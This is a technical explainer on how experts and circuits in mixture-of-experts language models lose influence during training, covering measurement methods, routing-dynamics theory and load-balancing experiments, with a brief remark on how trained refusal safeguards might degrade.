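# Do some learned modules lose influence as neural networks keep training?

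## What a module is, and how to tell that one has lost influence

A neural network computes its outputs using adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes step by step to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Different parts of a trained network often do different jobs, and a module is a part with a distinguishable function. Developers design some modules, while others form unplanned during training. A module may lose its function as training continues, because it stops receiving data, its weights shrink, or training gives it a different function. This matters for safety because developers train safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, into weights that later training continues to change.

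### Layers, experts and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. Attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and then a feed-forward network, itself a small neural network, transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so a module whose output shrinks to zero leaves the vector unchanged and doesn't break the model.

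In each layer of an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer instead has many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router, a small learned function that scores the experts for each token and picks the top few. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses four, or 3.125%. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. The open models listed in *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) range from Mixtral, with 8 experts per layer and 2 active per token, to Qwen3-Next, with 512 and 10.

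The layer goes back to Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. In today's transformers its output for a token vector $x$ is

$$y = x + \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x) + E_{\text{shared}}(x)$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of the $k$ experts the router has picked, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is its routing weight. The last term is the shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router decides. Its purpose, as Pan and colleagues explain, is to hold common knowledge that the other experts would otherwise each have to learn. Some models have one and some, such as Qwen3, do without.

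The routing weights come from raw scores $z_i$, usually through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S(x)} e^{z_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in S(x), \qquad g_i(x) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

If a token's two selected experts score 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Some models instead take the softmax over all experts before selecting, and others score each expert independently. In every case, an expert outside the top $k$ has weight zero, so it adds nothing to the output. It also gets no gradient from that token, which is the signal training uses to correct the model's parameters (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*).

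Modules also form in networks that have no router, where researchers call them circuits. A circuit is a group of attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention step) and neurons, often spread over several layers, that together carry out a recognisable computation. One well-known kind finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Every token passes through the same weights, and several circuits may share them. Because a circuit has no marked boundary, researchers have to find it before they can measure it.

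### Four measures of influence

The cheapest measure is an expert's share of tokens. Its load is the number of tokens the router sends it in a batch, and its fair share is the load under perfectly even use, $r = TK/E$ for $T$ tokens, $E$ experts and $K$ active per token. With 8,000 tokens, 64 experts and 8 active, the router makes 64,000 assignments and the fair share is 1,000. To sum up a layer's imbalance in one number, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced the maximal violation, or MaxVio:

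$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i L_i - r}{r}$$

where $L_i$ is the load of expert $i$. If the busiest expert receives 3,000 tokens, MaxVio is 2. Even use gives 0, and the ceiling in this example is 7 (in general $E/K - 1$), which the layer reaches when the same eight experts take every token.

MaxVio depends only on the busiest expert, so it can be low even when other experts are neglected. If ten of the 64 experts receive nothing and the other 54 split the work evenly, at about 1,185 tokens each, MaxVio is 0.19. This is well below the 0.72 that Wang and colleagues measured in a one-billion-parameter model with a conventional balancing loss, even though ten experts are idle. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) therefore adds the dead-expert ratio, the fraction of experts whose load is under 1% of the fair share (here, fewer than 10 tokens). A companion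 ratio uses a threshold of 25%, or 250 tokens. Both are 16% in this example. These ratios are usually averaged over layers, so they can still miss a problem confined to one layer among thirty.

Load also counts every selection equally, even though the router gives them different weights. The second measure, an expert's share of the combined routing weight, is the sum of its $g_i$ over all tokens divided by the total for the layer. Shazeer and colleagues observed that one expert may receive a few examples with large weights while another receives many with small ones. Some balancing rules can widen this gap between load and weight share. The rule of Wang and colleagues adds a bias to the scores of underused experts when the router picks its top $k$, but the original score still sets the weight on the output. An expert can therefore reach its fair share of tokens through selections that carry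 little weight. In an audit of several open models, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found layers of Kimi-K3 in which the bias overrode the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens.

Li, Jin and colleagues therefore compute MaxVio a second time, using routing weight instead of token counts. In a small comparison in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), where a router can select an expert and still give it a weight of exactly zero, one routing rule had a coefficient of variation (the spread of loads relative to their mean) of 0.341 when all selections were counted and 0.388 when zero-weight selections were left out. Routing weights can also be misleading. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes routing in which the weights balance overall while a small subset of experts gets all the assignments, which is possible if the sum includes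 weights for experts that narrowly missed selection.

The third measure is the size of an expert's output or of its weights. In the example above, an expert that receives exactly 1,000 tokens, with a routing weight of one eighth on each, has a perfectly balanced load and routing weight. But if its output vectors have length 0.01 while those of the seven experts selected alongside it have length 1, it supplies only about 0.14% of the summed output lengths, too little to have a noticeable effect on the next layer.

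Jin and colleagues trained a 60-billion-parameter model with 768 experts per layer, and in the lower layers the experts' weights fell below a tenth of their starting size while the loss and the load figures looked normal. This shrinkage compounds because an expert multiplies its input by two or more weight matrices in turn, so shrinking two matrices to a tenth of their size cuts the output to roughly a hundredth. *VideoEditor-MoE* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a 56-billion-parameter video model built from pretrained weights, where the expert weights shrank to a median of 1.62% of their original scale. Dense weights in the same run kept 52.4%, so the optimiser settings were shrinking all the weights. The experts shrank more because they get a task gradient only from the tokens they receive, which left them with less gradient to counteract the shrinkage.

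However, large weights or outputs are weak evidence that a module still has influence. When Jin and colleagues changed the optimiser so that the experts' weights stayed large, the model's performance on downstream tasks did not improve to match. The direction of an expert's output matters as well as its length. When a token has two selected experts, each with a routing weight of one half, and their outputs are identical, removing one and giving its weight to the other changes nothing. If the outputs are opposite and equally long, they cancel, and removing one in the same way leaves the other's output at full strength. The output sizes and routing weights are the same in both cases. *RAZOR* (2026) makes the general point that routing weights and output sizes together do not determine which expert is least harmful to delete.

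The last test is masking, which means switching the module off and measuring how much the model's behaviour worsens. It is the only one of the four tests that measures an effect directly. Only masking and size can also be used on circuits, since a circuit has no router to count tokens or assign weights. When Jin and colleagues masked every routed expert in a collapsed layer, the model's quality barely changed, which is much stronger evidence of lost influence than the small weights were.

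Masking has complications of its own. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, write the change in a layer's output after removing expert $j$ as

$$\Delta_j = g_j E_j(x) + \rho_j$$

Here $g_j E_j(x)$ is the lost contribution. The remainder $\rho_j$ covers the effect of the router selecting a replacement and changing the weights of the remaining experts. A good replacement can hide the importance of the expert it replaces, so a small effect from masking one expert doesn't show that a whole group is dispensable. In the four models Liu and colleagues tested, the experts marked for removal with and without the remainder overlapped by about 95% or more in most cases, and by about 85% in the worst case.

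The measured damage also depends on how the tester switches the expert off. If the masked expert had a weight of 0.25, the tester can leave the other weights alone, so that they total 0.75, or scale them up by a third to bring the total back to 1. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) explains that if the method departs from the weighting rule used in training, it changes the scale of the layer's output as well as removing the expert. Some of the measured damage may then come from the change in scale.

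### How far the measures disagree

Work on pruning, the permanent removal of experts to save memory, shows that an expert's apparent importance depends heavily on how it is measured. Liu and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When they removed the experts that received the fewest tokens from general web text, the score on EvalPlus, a programming test, fell from 0.871 to 0.000, while the average on multiple-choice questions fell only from 0.737 to 0.732. When they instead removed the experts with the smallest average output over the tokens each received, the programming score was 0.868. Counting tokens worked nearly as well, at 0.862, when they used programming data instead of web text. Most likely, some experts that programming needs receive few tokens from web text, so their low load reflected the choice of text as much as the experts themselves.

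Token counts can be a poor guide to an expert's influence even when they are collected on data that matches the task. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed half the experts of Kimi-K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, after collecting statistics on data that included programming tasks. The intact model scored 0.554 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. It scored 0.000 when the experts to remove were chosen by token count and 0.576 when they were chosen by average weighted output size. Token counts are still reasonable for a first screen, though not for a final judgment. *FN-Prune* (2026) cites earlier work in which they predicted the damage well enough for quality to decline smoothly at moderate levels of pruning.

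Showing that a module has lost influence requires measuring its influence on the same inputs at two points in training. Some idle experts never had any influence. *OLMoE* (2024) describes a run without a balancing rule in which the first layer sent all tokens to a single expert at the outset, and most of the others remained "dead weights". The weights of the experts that Jin and colleagues tracked grew at first and then shrank, which is closer to a loss of influence, although growing weights do not prove that an expert was ever useful.

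### Four ways of losing influence

An expert is starved when it receives so few tokens that it gets almost no training signal, and a dead expert is the extreme case. Starvation tends to reinforce itself, because the favoured experts train faster and the router then picks them more often.

In hidden collapse, an expert still receives tokens, but its output contributes almost nothing. The shrunken experts described by Jin and colleagues are the clearest example. Li and colleagues describe a related condition in which tokens are spread evenly across experts, but several experts respond to similar tokens and produce weak outputs, so no single one of them matters much.

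Overwriting happens when further training changes a module's weights to do something else. The module may still be active and important afterwards, but not for its old task. In bypassing, the weights stay mostly unchanged, but the network stops relying on the module. In an MoE model, the router sends the inputs to other experts. In a dense network, a different circuit takes over the task, or later layers stop using the old circuit's output.

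The measures should give a different pattern for each:

| | Share of tokens and routing weight | Size of output or weights | Masking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation | Near zero | Variable, often small | Little change |
| Hidden collapse | Can be normal | Output near zero in the clearest cases | Little change |
| Overwriting | Can be normal | Can be normal | Harms the new task, not the old one |
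| Bypassing | Falls on the inputs concerned | Largely unchanged | Little change on those inputs |

The old behaviour disappears whether training overwrites a module or bypasses it. One way to tell which happened is to force the old inputs back through the module. If the behaviour returns, the module kept its function and was bypassed. The difference matters for repair because rerouting can undo a bypass but cannot restore overwritten weights.

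Any of these could conceivably happen to the parts of a model that produce refusals or other trained safeguards. Ordinary text rarely uses a refusal module, so the module might starve or shrink. Fine-tuning for a new purpose might overwrite it, or a shift in routing might send harmful requests around it. Experiments would have to establish whether refusal depends on a few identifiable parts; if it is spread across the whole network, losing one module would have little effect. An expert that matters only for rare inputs can look idle on average text, as the programming experts in Qwen3 apparently did in the pruning results. Masking such an expert on average text would show almost no damage, so a useful test would have to mask modules on harmful requests and compare the results with the same test on an earlier copy of the model.

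## Theory: why a small lead grows and how slowly a neglected expert returns

The self-reinforcing loop behind starvation can start from a small difference between experts. If one does slightly better on the first batches, training raises its routing score, so it receives more tokens and its lead grows. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever described this loop in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013), which studied small image and speech classifiers whose MoE layers blended the outputs of all the experts instead of picking a few. Under ordinary gradient descent, the experts that did best on the first few examples overpowered the rest. To prevent this, they kept a running total of each expert's routing weight and gave a weight of zero to any expert whose total was too far above the average. They then removed this cap for a second phase of training. Shazeer and colleagues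 observed the same loop in much larger layers and replaced the cap with an added loss that penalises uneven routing weights.

The loop follows from how gradients reach the experts. In a layer that blends all the outputs, the correction an expert gets from an example is proportional to its routing weight, so an expert with a weight of 0.9 gets nine times the correction of an expert with 0.1. In a top-$k$ layer, the experts outside the top $k$ get none. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) traced the updates for the experts that do process a token, and found that the router's weight vector for such an expert and the expert's own input weights both move along the token's vector. If the expert helped, the router will give it more weight on similar tokens, which the expert is also learning to process. The loop can therefore run separately for different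 kinds of input, and an expert may have a secure lead on one kind of text while receiving almost none of another.

### When balance becomes unstable

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduced the loop to two experts with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$. At each step the router picks one of them at random, with probabilities given by the softmax of $z_i/\tau$, where a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choice less sensitive to the scores. Both scores then change:

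$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\,\big(c \cdot \mathbf{1}[i \text{ picked}] - \gamma z_i + b_i\big)$$

The picked expert gains a reinforcement $c$, both scores decay towards zero at rate $\gamma$, and $b_i$ is a constant push for or against expert $i$. When the step size $\eta$ is small, the random choices average out, and the gap $y = z_1 - z_2$ follows

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = c \tanh\frac{y}{2\tau} - \gamma y + h, \qquad h = b_1 - b_2$$

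The tanh term is the difference between the two experts' shares of the tokens. If neither expert has a built-in advantage ($h = 0$), a small gap grows at rate $c/2\tau - \gamma$. Balance is therefore stable when $c$ is below $2\gamma\tau$ and unstable when it is above. With $\gamma = \tau = 1$, the critical feedback strength is 2. The experts settle at a split of 93 to 7 at $c = 3$ and 98 to 2 at $c = 4$. Which expert gets the larger share is random.

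Below the threshold, a built-in asymmetry has a modest effect. With $h = 0.2$, the split is 55 to 45 without reinforcement and 60 to 40 at $c = 1$. Above the threshold, the outcome also depends on the past, which is called hysteresis. At $c = 4$ the model has two stable states for every $h$ between about −1.07 and 1.07, so an expert that has taken the lead keeps it even when the asymmetry moderately favours its rival. Once the asymmetry against the leader passes about 1.07, the layer jumps to the other state and stays there when $h$ returns to zero. Removing the original cause of an expert's neglect may therefore not end the neglect.

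For $N$ experts the threshold rises to $N\gamma\tau$, but this threshold only determines whether the balanced state survives small disturbances. With eight experts, $\gamma = \tau = 1$ and $c = 5$, the balanced state is stable because 5 is less than 8. But the same equations have another stable state in which one expert takes about 94% of the tokens, and a large enough disturbance early in training could move the layer into it.

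The model's main weakness is that the picked expert is reinforced whether or not it performs well. The model therefore assumes the feedback loop and derives only its consequences. Kiselev also trained a few small networks in which the reinforcement has to come from the loss. In one, a router sent each image of a handwritten digit to one of two experts, each with only four hidden units. As Kiselev increased the constant push towards one expert, the load became more uneven and accuracy fell, while a balancing penalty reduced both effects. The experts had to be this small because a wide one can classify all the digits alone, so losing the other barely reduces accuracy. Picking a single expert could also leave an expert idle, and recovery was then much harder than the smooth equations predict.

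### How long recovery takes

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, start from a loss instead of a reward for being picked. Their layer blends the outputs of all the experts, weighted by softmax probabilities $p_i$, and training reduces the squared distance between the blend and a target. Let $s_i$ be the slope of the loss with respect to $p_i$, so that the expert with the lowest slope is the one that most deserves more probability. Gradient descent then changes each score at the rate

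$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(\bar{s} - s_i), \qquad \bar{s} = \sum_k p_k s_k$$

Take two experts, and let $p$ be the neglected one's probability and $a$ its advantage, meaning that its slope is lower than its rival's by $a$. Then $\bar{s}$ exceeds its slope by $(1-p)a$, so its score rises at the rate $a\,p(1-p)$. The rival's score falls at the same rate, and the difference between them changes at $2a\,p(1-p)$. A softmax probability changes at $p(1-p)$ times the rate of that difference, which gives

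$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2a\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

A small probability slows an expert's return in two ways. An expert with a probability of 1% supplies about 1% of the blend, so changing its score barely affects the loss. Any rise in the score then increases the probability by only about 1% of that rise.

The time to get from $p_0$ back to 0.05 with a constant advantage is

$$t = \frac{1}{a}\int_{p_0}^{0.05} \frac{du}{2u^2(1-u)^2}$$

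The return time is about $42/a$ from $p_0 = 0.01$, $494/a$ from 0.001 and $5{,}000/a$ from 0.0001. For very small starting values it approaches $1/(2ap_0)$, so starting ten times lower makes the return take ten times as long. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With $a = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the return from 0.001 would take about 49,000 steps.

Neglect would matter much less under a different update rule. Xu and colleagues compare gradient descent on the scores with a rule in which the factor $p(1-p)$ appears only once, and with one that adjusts the probabilities directly. Their formulas give these times to reach 0.05:

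| Starting probability | Gradient descent on scores | Factor $p(1-p)$ once | Direct adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $42/a$ | $1.7/a$ | $0.08/a$ |
| 0.001 | $494/a$ | $4.0/a$ | $0.10/a$ |

Assuming a constant advantage is also optimistic, since the rival keeps learning. In the two-expert model, recovery depends on the advantage accumulated over time. To get back to 0.05, an expert that fell to 0.01 needs a total of 42, and one that fell to 0.001 needs 494. If the advantage starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 100 units of time, the total never exceeds 100. The first expert can still recover, but the second never does, even though it is better than its rival throughout.

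### Quicker recovery, further decline and the long-run limit

With three or more experts, the neglected expert's probability also depends on what happens among the others. Xu and colleagues derive

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)^2\Big[\Lambda + p\,\big(1 + \textstyle\sum_k w_k^2\big)\,\Delta\Big]$$

where $w_k$ is expert $k$'s share of the probability held by the others, and $\Delta$ is the neglected expert's advantage over their weighted average. The new term $\Lambda$ is the covariance between the others' shares and their slopes. It is positive when the experts with the largest shares tend to be the worse ones. Training then pushes down the scores of the leaders, and every other expert's probability rises in proportion, including the neglected one's.

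If $\Lambda$ stays above some positive value for the whole recovery, $p$ grows roughly exponentially and the recovery time depends on the logarithm of $1/p_0$. With a constant $\Lambda$ and no other advantage, recovery from $p_0 = 0.001$ takes 2.4 times as long as from $p_0 = 0.01$, compared with about 12 times as long in the two-expert case. Xu and colleagues confirmed both patterns numerically, but in systems built to hold the relevant terms steady. In training, $\Lambda$ may not stay positive, because the router is correcting the ranking that makes it positive.

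The covariance can also be negative, and then even the best expert may lose probability. Suppose two established experts hold 70% and 30% of the remaining probability and have slopes of −0.3 and 0.7, while the neglected expert has a slope of −1, the best of the three. Here $\Lambda$ is −0.084 and the other term is $1.58p$, so the neglected expert's probability falls whenever it is below about 0.053. This happens because the router is raising the stronger established expert's score, which takes probability from both the weaker established expert and the neglected one. The decline slows once the stronger established expert holds nearly all the remaining probability, because $\Lambda$ then approaches zero.

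Whether the decline ends in total exclusion depends on whether the experts can learn. If their outputs are fixed, the router's probability for an expert that the best blend does not need can fall towards zero. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples with three fixed experts, the unneeded expert's probability fell from a third to 0.16% by time 2,000. If the experts are trainable, however slowly, their theorem rules out total exclusion. As the experts learn to match the target, the error shrinks exponentially, and so does the gradient that drives the router. The router's scores therefore settle at finite values, so every expert keeps a positive probability.

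The guaranteed minimum can be extremely small. If two experts start with equal probabilities and learn as fast as the router, and the initial error and the size of the initial expert outputs are both 1, the bound is about 6 in a million. For eight experts under the same conditions, it is below $10^{-63}$. Actual probabilities may settle far above these bounds, but the theorem does not guarantee recovery. An expert stops declining because the error vanishes, and the gradient that could have brought it back vanishes too.

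### A test in a small transformer

Xu and colleagues tested whether the router's gradient helps a suppressed expert recover in a real language model. They trained a six-layer transformer on news text without a balancing rule, with eight experts per layer and two active per token. After about 30,000 steps, they chose the least used expert in each of the four middle layers, considering only those with an average probability of at least 0.05. They suppressed these experts for 1,024 steps and then set their average probability to 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04.

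They continued training twice from each starting state, with identical batches. One run was normal. In the other, they changed the router's gradient only for text in the news category where the suppressed expert had its highest probability. There, they replaced the gradients for the suppressed expert and its most-used competitor with the average of the two. This removed the signal that would have separated the two experts on that category and left the rest of the gradient unchanged.

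An expert counted as recovered when its average probability was at least 0.05 at two successive checks, 64 steps apart. Over 16 paired seeds, removing the signal raised the mean recovery time by 44 steps (95% interval 31 to 58), from 796 to 841. This mean counts experts that did not recover within 1,024 steps as taking 1,024. The proportion that did recover in that time fell from 44.5% to 35.9%. When each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens, the delay was 59 steps over eight seeds.

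The signal therefore contributes to recovery, but removing it delayed recovery by only about 6%, and more than a third of the experts recovered without it. Gradients from the other categories and changes in the token vectors presumably caused much of the recovery. The evidence is also weakened because Xu and colleagues chose mean recovery time as their measure after seeing the recovery trajectories. They also did not test removing an equally large but unrelated part of the gradient, so some of the delay might come from disturbing the gradient at all.

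The experiment also doesn't show which recovery law holds in a transformer. In the normally trained copies, 11% of the experts recovered from 0.005, 23% from 0.01, 58% from 0.02 and 86% from 0.04. Deeper suppression clearly takes longer to undo, but both the inverse and the logarithmic law predict this. In a separate test without token limits, 24 of 32 suppressed experts recovered within 1,024 steps of their release, while none of those that the researchers kept suppressed did. Neglected experts can therefore often recover without a balancing rule, at least if they have already trained for 30,000 steps. The result may not apply to experts neglected from the start, which lack that training.

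### Frozen routers and early leads

A router can also stop learning because its scores become too large. *Why Routers Freeze*, by Dhir, Cevher and Vankadara, analyses networks with a fixed number of experts as their width, the size of their internal vectors, goes to infinity. Under the standard rules for setting initial weights and learning rates, the router's scores diverge after a single step in which the network changes its internal features. The routing weights then go to their extreme values and the router's gradient vanishes, so the router keeps its current assignment, whether or not it is balanced. This is the limiting case of the slow return in the two-expert model, where a gap of 20 between the scores leaves the weaker expert with a probability of about two in a billion and a recovery time of about $240{,}000{,}000/a$.

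Dhir and colleagues show that a different scaling rule, μP, prevents the freeze by keeping updates at a stable size as width grows. But if the layer blends all the experts, they remain statistically identical and never specialise. With a softmax router, the gradient vanishes again because all the slopes $s_i$ are equal. Top-$k$ selection lets the experts diverge, since tiny random differences determine which ones the router picks. In *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026) use another method to reach a similar conclusion, that without top-$k$ selection, noise or random biases, the experts stay identical throughout training. So in very wide networks, the first lead may come mostly from chance differences in the starting weights. Real networks have finite width, so they would show these effects only approximately.

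The size of that first lead depends on the vectors entering the router. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, studied balance at random initialisation. If $v_i$ is the router's weight vector for expert $i$ and $m$ is the average of the token vectors $x$, the score splits into two parts:

$$v_i \cdot x = v_i \cdot m + v_i \cdot (x - m)$$

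The first part is the same for every token, so it pushes all tokens toward the same experts. When the token vectors are diverse, the second, token-specific part dominates, and even a random router spreads tokens across experts. When the vectors are nearly identical, the router sends most tokens to the same few experts. For vectors of length 1 with an average cosine similarity of 0.9, the first part is typically three times as large as the second; at 0.1, it is a third as large. Token vectors can become more alike in deep transformers, and the three researchers argue that scaling by $1/\sqrt{L}$ in a network of $L$ layers improves the initial balance.

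They also observed that balance lasted better with Muon, an optimiser that gives each weight matrix an update of standard size however weak its gradient. This fits the feedback-loop explanation, because under Muon a busy expert should no longer learn faster than a quiet one. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, expected the same benefit in small models balanced by a bias on the scores, but found the opposite in the first MoE layer. The gap between the largest and smallest bias in that layer averaged 0.194 with Muon and 0.084 with AdamW, the usual optimiser. Soon after the learning rate warmed up, the layer's busiest expert was receiving four to seven times its fair share.

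The cause seems to have been the shared part of the scores. In the smaller model, the vectors entering that router had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 under Muon and 0.07 under AdamW. When Hernanz subtracted their average before routing, the overload disappeared over the first 3,000 steps and the loss barely changed. An expert can evidently take a large lead without learning faster than the others, so equalising the size of their updates is not enough to prevent this. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. According to Hernanz, the earlier comparison covered the first 1,000 steps of one seed without any balancing rule, and in the runs without depth scaling the first layer was about equally uneven under both optimisers.

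### Where real training differs

The recovery model has one target for all inputs, so a few experts can handle them all. In text, different tokens have different targets, so an expert's average probability can be misleading. An expert with a probability of 0.01 on every token recovers slowly, as described above. Another with the same average might have a probability near 1 on 1% of the tokens and almost zero on the rest. That expert learns normally from the tokens it gets and may be in no danger of losing influence.

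The guarantee against total exclusion requires the error to reach zero. Xu and colleagues extend it from the square loss to other losses that reach zero, but a language model cannot predict every next word with certainty. Because some error remains, the router may keep receiving gradients, and the argument for a finite limit no longer applies. The recovery times in the table also cannot be applied directly to layers with many more experts, because a probability of 0.05 is 40% of an equal share among eight experts but about 26 times an equal share among 512.

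Two further differences could have opposite effects on recovery time. In the recovery model, a neglected expert always gets at least a weak gradient. In a top-$k$ layer, it gets none from the tokens that go elsewhere, so its return depends on indirect changes, such as a fall in its competitors' scores or updates from tokens it still processes. Neglect could therefore last longer than in the model. AdamW, which Xu and colleagues used for their transformer, could shorten it. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a weak but consistent gradient can still produce steps of normal size. The neglected expert's score would then climb steadily, and its recovery time would be logarithmic instead of inverse.

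The model also leaves out how optimisers change an expert while it is neglected. Weight decay, the routine shrinking of all weights during training, can weaken the expert and so reduce the advantage it needs to return. Balancing rules, by contrast, favour underused experts whether or not they have an advantage. Ahrac and colleagues point out that when the rule is an added loss, every expert's router weights receive a gradient from every token, including tokens the expert does not process.

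## Controlled experiments: training with and without load balancing

Load-balancing rules break the feedback loop by adjusting routing based on how many tokens each expert receives. Some rules add a term to the loss, which changes the router's weights, while others add a bias to the router's scores, which changes only which experts are selected. The two approaches can affect a dead expert very differently.

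### The auxiliary loss

An expert's token count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Shazeer and colleagues therefore penalised a smooth estimate of the load, using the square of its coefficient of variation, and a heavier penalty reduced the load on the busiest expert. The version in common use today, often called the switch loss after Google's Switch Transformer, multiplies the count by a quantity that does have a gradient:

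$$L_{\text{aux}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all assignments in the batch, $P_i$ is its average router probability, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. Training treats $f_i$ as a constant and adjusts only $P_i$. Without $\alpha$, the term equals 1 when all experts are used equally. With 64 experts and one pick per token, it is about 64 when the router sends every token to the same expert with near certainty.

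For a single token in a batch of $T$, with router probabilities $p_i$, the derivative with respect to the score of expert $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\alpha N}{T}\, p_i \Big( f_i - \sum_j f_j p_j \Big)$$

Training lowers the loss, so the expert's score rises when its load is below the average load of all experts, weighted by this token's probabilities. But the factor $p_i$ makes this upward push weakest for the experts to which the router gives the lowest probabilities. Suppose two experts have 90% and 10% of the load. If a token gives the expert with less load a probability of 0.1, the push is $0.144\,\alpha/T$. At a probability of 0.001, it is $0.0016\,\alpha/T$, about 90 times weaker.

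The loss also competes with the language-modelling objective. If that objective steadily favours some experts, the router settles where the two effects cancel, and some imbalance remains. Hou and Yurtsever show that this imbalance shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$ but never reaches zero. Developers can increase $\alpha$, but the model may then predict text less well.

### Balancing with a bias

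To avoid that conflict, Wang and colleagues took balancing out of the loss. After each batch, they compare the number of tokens $c_i$ that expert $i$ received with the average $\bar c$ and update its bias:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

Every bias starts at zero, and $u$ is usually 0.001. The size of the error doesn't affect the size of the update, so when the fair share is 1,000 tokens, an expert that received 999 gets the same increase in bias as an expert that received none. The counts come from the previous batch because using counts from the current text to choose experts would leak information about later tokens into the prediction of earlier ones.

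In a model with one billion parameters, MaxVio was 0.04 with this rule and 0.72 with the auxiliary loss. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was also lower with the rule, at 9.50 compared with 9.56. At three billion parameters, it was 7.92 compared with 7.97. With an update rate of 0.0001, the biases adjusted too slowly early in training, and with a rate of 0.01 they fluctuated later on.

Hou and Yurtsever accumulate the error itself instead of its sign:

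$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + K_I e_i, \qquad e_i = \frac{r - L_i}{r}$$

The error $e_i$ is 1 for an expert with no tokens, 0 for one at its fair share $r$, and negative for one above it, so the bias moves faster when the error is large. Wang and colleagues had tried a version of this rule and found slightly better balance (MaxVio of 0.028 to 0.040) but slightly worse perplexity (9.51 to 9.53).

Another approach, expert-choice routing, guarantees balance by having each expert select a fixed number of tokens, but whether an expert selects a token then depends on later tokens. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts and an average of two experts per token, this could leak about 50 bits of information per token, enough to identify the next token.

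### Why an accumulating bias brings back a dead expert

Suppose an expert receives no tokens because its score is always at least 0.02 below the score it needs for selection. Its error is 1 at every step, so with $K_I = 0.0001$ its bias rises by 0.0001 per step. If the competing expert's bias is steady, a gap of 0.02 closes in 200 steps. The router could widen the gap in the meantime, but softmax scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can be at most 1, which would take about 10,000 steps to close.

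A proportional rule sets the bias to $K_P e_i$, where $e_i$ is the latest error. For a dead expert, this bias is constant at $K_P$. If $K_P$ is 0.01 and the gap is 0.02, the expert stays unselected for as long as the gap persists, because the bias doesn't grow with the time the expert has gone unused.

Hou and Yurtsever tested both rules in a model with 2.25 billion parameters, 64 experts per layer and eight active per token. They trained it for 33,000 steps, switching from books to code halfway through, and measured the loads over the last 2,000 steps. Without balancing, about 16% of the experts were dead.

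| Bias rule | Strength | Dead experts | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.0001 | 15.0% | 5.62 |
| Proportional | 0.001 | 10.7% | 5.10 |
| Proportional | 0.01 | 1.2% | 2.86 |
| Proportional | 0.1 | 5.6% | 5.33 |
| Proportional | 1 | 8.3% | 5.73 |
| Accumulating | 0.0001 | 0% | 0.40 |

Strengthening the proportional push closes more of the gaps up to a strength of 0.01. Beyond that, the push overcorrects, because the bias computed from one batch acts on the next. An expert underused in one step becomes overused in the next and is then pushed out again. At a strength of 1, only 58% of the experts received any tokens in a typical step.

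The accumulating rule can also be too strong. At the highest settings, every token in a step went to the same expert, and a different expert took its place later. MaxVio reached its ceiling of 7, but the dead-expert ratio was zero because every expert received tokens at some point in the 2,000 steps. A very low setting of 0.00001 left 0.1% of the experts dead because their biases rose too slowly.

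The auxiliary loss can also keep nearly every expert in use if its coefficient is large enough. In the same model, it left 16.2% of the experts dead at a coefficient of 0.0001, 3.6% at 0.001, 0.06% at 0.01 and none at 0.1.

A revived expert may learn slowly even when it receives a normal load of tokens, because neither bias rule raises its routing weight.

### Experiments with neglected experts

Zhang (2026), in *E = T · H/(O+B)*, reports a run in which some dead experts became active again under a balancing loss. The model sorted Tiny-ImageNet images into 200 classes, using 16 experts with two active per image. The number of dead experts fell from 12 at epoch 10 to 4 at epoch 80, where an epoch is one pass through the training images.

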